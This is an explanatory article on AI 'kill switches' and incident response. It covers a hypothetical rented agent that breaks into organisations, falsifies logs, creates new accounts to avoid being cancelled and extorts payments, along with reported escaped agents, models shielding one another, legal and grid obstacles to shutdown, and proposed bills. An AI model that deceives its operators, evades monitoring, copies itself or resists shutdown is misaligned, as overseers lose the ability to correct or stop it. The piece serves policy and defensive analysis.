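A capable system could make several of the six steps fail together, for example by sending its operators false records or by persuading the people who would order a shutdown. This would greatly reduce the protection the steps offer. Suppose each of the first five has a 20% chance of failing (an invented figure). If the failures were independent, all five would fail in only about one in 3,000 incidents. Now suppose instead that one incident in ten involves a system that defeats each step 80% of the time, and that each step fails 13% of the time in other incidents. Each step still fails in about 20% of incidents overall, but all five fail in about 3% of them, roughly 100 times as often as when failures are independent. Colgan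 and colleagues therefore describe a complete failure as something a hostile system would try to arrange, rather than as bad luck.

### A rented agent that no developer can switch off

In the main example, a mid-sized firm builds an agent on a licensed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It then begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

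The firm can't rely on monitoring because the agent gives it false logs. Cancelling the agent's accounts doesn't work either, because the agent has created new ones under the firm's verified billing arrangement and nobody has a complete list. The developer can't shut the agent down because it doesn't control the agent or the machines.

The data centre's operator could still disconnect the machines, but it would have to know which ones, and it might hesitate to cut off a paying customer whose records look normal. If it refused, officials would need a court order, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic way to force a shutdown.

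The example is deliberately limited to a moderately dangerous agent, because officials facing a threat to civilisation might disregard the legal obstacles. No known agent in 2026 broke into hundreds of organisations or financed itself, as the one in the example does. But the licensing arrangement at the centre of the example is ordinary and needs no advance in AI.

### Why officials can't just cut the power

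Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that American electricity rules make no provision for quickly disconnecting an industrial site. The people who wrote the rules did not expect that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but by then an AI agent there could have copied itself elsewhere.

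Federal officials have emergency powers over electricity, which Congress designed for wartime and sudden crises. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used them to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. A president might try to stretch the same powers to cut off a data centre's electricity. The company could challenge the order, and nobody would know in advance whether it would stand.

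Even a lawful order to cut grid power might not stop the computers, because data centres have backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that in July the department told East Coast data centres to switch to their generators, to leave more power for air conditioning. A sudden disconnection can also disturb other customers' supply. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that when a power line failed near Washington, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup in about 30 seconds, and lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago.

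Someone would therefore also have to turn off the generators. Anyone who can enter the building to do that can also turn off the computers, so cutting grid power is mainly useful when officials can't get in. In that case, they could block fuel deliveries and wait for the generators to run out, but this would give the agent more time.

A faster court process would probably help more than new powers over the grid. A law could, for example, require a judge to be on call for such cases and every large data centre to name someone who can disconnect a customer at any hour. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

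### Gaps in emergency planning

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND found weaknesses at earlier stages of a response. Governments and developers did not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to look for. Detection depended on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with few outside checks. People could modify open-weight models with hardly any oversight. There was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and other ordinary security tools might not contain a system that had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

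Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, tracking of computing resources, and regular exercises. Reporting rules have advanced since then, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. California requires AI developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

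But a company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI took 12 days to connect its escaped agents to the Hugging Face attack, and the firm in the Brown example would have had nothing to report for weeks.

Officials may also need time to recognise an emergency. After outages in November 2026 at organisations including Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US government had to investigate before it could rule out a cyberattack, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). A warning scale such as IST's could speed up the response, but only if officials agree in advance what to do at each level.

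### Easy local switches and weak incentives

Michael Vermeer of RAND considers it technically trivial to cut off an AI system locally and almost impossible to do so worldwide. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists three options he has studied for a worldwide stop: specialised AI tools, an internet shutdown, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would disable electronics over a huge area. Shutting down the internet or destroying electronics on that scale would itself be a disaster. AI agents that hunted down a rogue system might do less damage, but they might protect it instead, as models protected one another in the Berkeley experiments.

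Vermeer also doubts that companies would use even a simple switch. "The incentives are just not aligned", he told Hall, because a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs. A shutdown is worthwhile when

chance that the danger is real × harm prevented > cost of shutting down

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown costs $500 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the danger is real. Society gains from the shutdown if the chance that the danger is real is above 5%. If the company bears the whole cost of the shutdown but would have to pay for only $1 billion of the harm, it gains only when that chance is above 50%. This difference is a strong argument for letting someone outside the company order a shutdown. Reducing the cost of a shutdown would also help. If customers had backups that cut the cost to $100 million, the thresholds would fall to 1% for society and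 10% for the company.

Someone still has to judge how likely the danger is, often with incomplete information. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond, and that without the right policies they "have no prayer" with a kill switch.

### Incidents to manage and incidents to prevent

Gruetzemacher starts from the Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If control can be regained, governments need plans to contain the system, remove the threat and repair the damage. If it can't, no response plan will help, and people can only prevent the loss of control from happening.

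Gruetzemacher's approach to prevention includes both making AI safer and changing the infrastructure that a system would need to take over. For example, hardware could require cryptographic permission before an autonomous machine acts, and energy facilities could have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. They could make recovery possible, though extremely costly, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible.

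Gruetzemacher then divides the manageable incidents by cause, into accidental and adversarial. In an accidental incident, systems might interact too quickly for people to intervene, though none is trying to defeat human control. The remedy is a circuit breaker that acts automatically and is easy to reset, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. In an adversarial incident, the system adapts to people's responses, so officials have to escalate deliberately and check the result of each measure. The table gives examples for three levels of severity.

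| Severity | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| Class 1 | Shutting down networks, denying the system computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
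| Class 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure that crosses borders |

Officials would also have to remove an adversarial system before lifting containment, because a dormant copy could start the incident again.

The two kinds may be hard to tell apart at first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, but they also coordinated and worked around obstacles as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and argues that a response should still work when both are poor. That seems optimistic, since no response can start until a person or a program has detected something.

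The framework is more useful for deciding what to prepare first. Gruetzemacher argues that governments can introduce circuit breakers now with little political risk. Severe measures need much more preparation, since a long power cut could disable life-support equipment. Leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know supplies of food, medicine and electricity can withstand it.

### Bills in the US Congress

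Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested mandatory kill switches on September 14, as part of that month's dispute over slowing AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had already introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress in July. The bill would require companies to be able to stop running a model, suspend particular users, and shut the system down completely.

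The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after a qualifying incident. These include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine would ruin a company with annual revenue of $500 million (about $1.4 million a day), but one with $50 billion (about $137 million a day) might find paying it cheaper than switching off its main product.

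The bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and only to companies that offer those systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so it might not have covered the attack that prompted it.

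The rented agent in the Brown example would probably also fall outside the bill. The mid-sized firm running it is unlikely to earn $500 million from it, and the developer, which might meet the revenue test, can't switch it off. The department could update the definitions every year, which might close some of these gaps without a new law.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
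| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a shutdown capability and let Homeland Security order its use | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require developers to build in a way for people to shut a system down | Blocked in the Senate on September 16; House bill introduced on September 24 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have the government's standards institute write guidelines for identifying, monitoring and revoking the access of AI agents | Introduced in the House on September 15 |

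The Senate's rejection of the Emergency Button Act is weak evidence of how much support the bill had. John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation by rushing to act before it understands the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

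Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends in January. If it fails this year, its chances should improve in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will join the House leadership. But Giella notes that President Trump threatened before the midterm elections to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

### Britain and China

The UK government has rejected calls for a kill switch. Hale (2026) reported the refusal in September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, along with the objection that stopping AI in Britain would not stop superintelligences created in the United States. That is a good reason not to rely on a British switch alone, but Britain still needs to be able to stop systems running there, including agents like those the AI Security Institute had to shut down in July.

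China has gone further in treating AI as a possible emergency. Zhang and colleagues report that its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases China already uses for other disasters: preparing, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. The committee's broader, non-binding safety framework also includes preventing loss of control as a principle.

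This gives Chinese officials an established system for assigning responsibility and mobilising resources. But Zhang and colleagues say current measures mainly address harmful content and security problems, and preparation for catastrophic risks remains underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at particular thresholds. Several American companies have made such commitments and then weakened them, so the requirement would work better if companies could not revise their thresholds on their own.

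### Chips that need permission to run

Officials could stop a rogue system without finding it if its chips needed regular permission to run. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that each data centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop if none arrived. Backup generators would not keep a system running on these chips, and copies of the model on them would stop too.

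Reliability would be a serious problem. A permission service that works 99.99% of the time is still unavailable for about 53 minutes a year. If chips stopped after one missed permission message, each failure could halt every AI service that depended on them. Designers could let the chips run for an hour without a message, but a rogue system could then also keep running for up to an hour after the authorities withdrew permission.

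The control would also take years to spread. If total AI computing power doubled every year, older chips stayed in use, and every new chip had the control from now on, the older chips would provide an eighth of the total after three years. That eighth would equal all the AI computing power that exists today, and an escaped system might need very little of it. Other countries might also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could turn off. Anyone who took over the permission service could disable AI across the economy.

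### The case against a general kill switch

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates considers the debate premature and would prefer mandatory monitoring. Giella reports him as saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to shut down. That description fits the incidents of 2026, and better monitoring would have shortened most of them. But monitoring alone does not stop an AI system, and a shutdown system may take a long time to build.

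A stronger objection is the harm to people who depend on AI. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a sudden shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world, so organisations need plans for carrying on without AI. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about the Kill Switch Act. The bill would require Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of the system. An earlier version would help if the fault were in the new model, but not if an agent had compromised the servers that run both.

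False alarms could make a national switch especially disruptive. If a detector wrongly reported an emergency on one day in 1,000, and a real emergency came once in 20 years, there would be about seven false alarms for every real emergency. Resetting a single data centre seven times might be tolerable, but shutting down a country's AI services that often probably would not be.

A government could also abuse the power. The Kill Switch Act's definition of a loss of control includes a system that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could cover an agent that makes an unwanted purchase. The department's response would have to be proportionate, and a company could appeal to a federal court. But the order would stay in force while the department reconsidered it, and a request for reconsideration would fail if the department did not answer within five days. Administrations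 can stretch emergency authority a long way, as when one used wartime electricity powers to keep coal plants open. An order that lapsed after a few days unless a judge renewed it would still allow a fast response and would be harder to misuse.

A national switch also has limited reach. An order from Washington can't delete published weights from private computers or turn off a server in a country that declines to help. Gruetzemacher considers international coordination essential once a system has spread across borders. Even with that coordination, a copy could survive on any suitable machine whose owner was careless or unwilling to cooperate.
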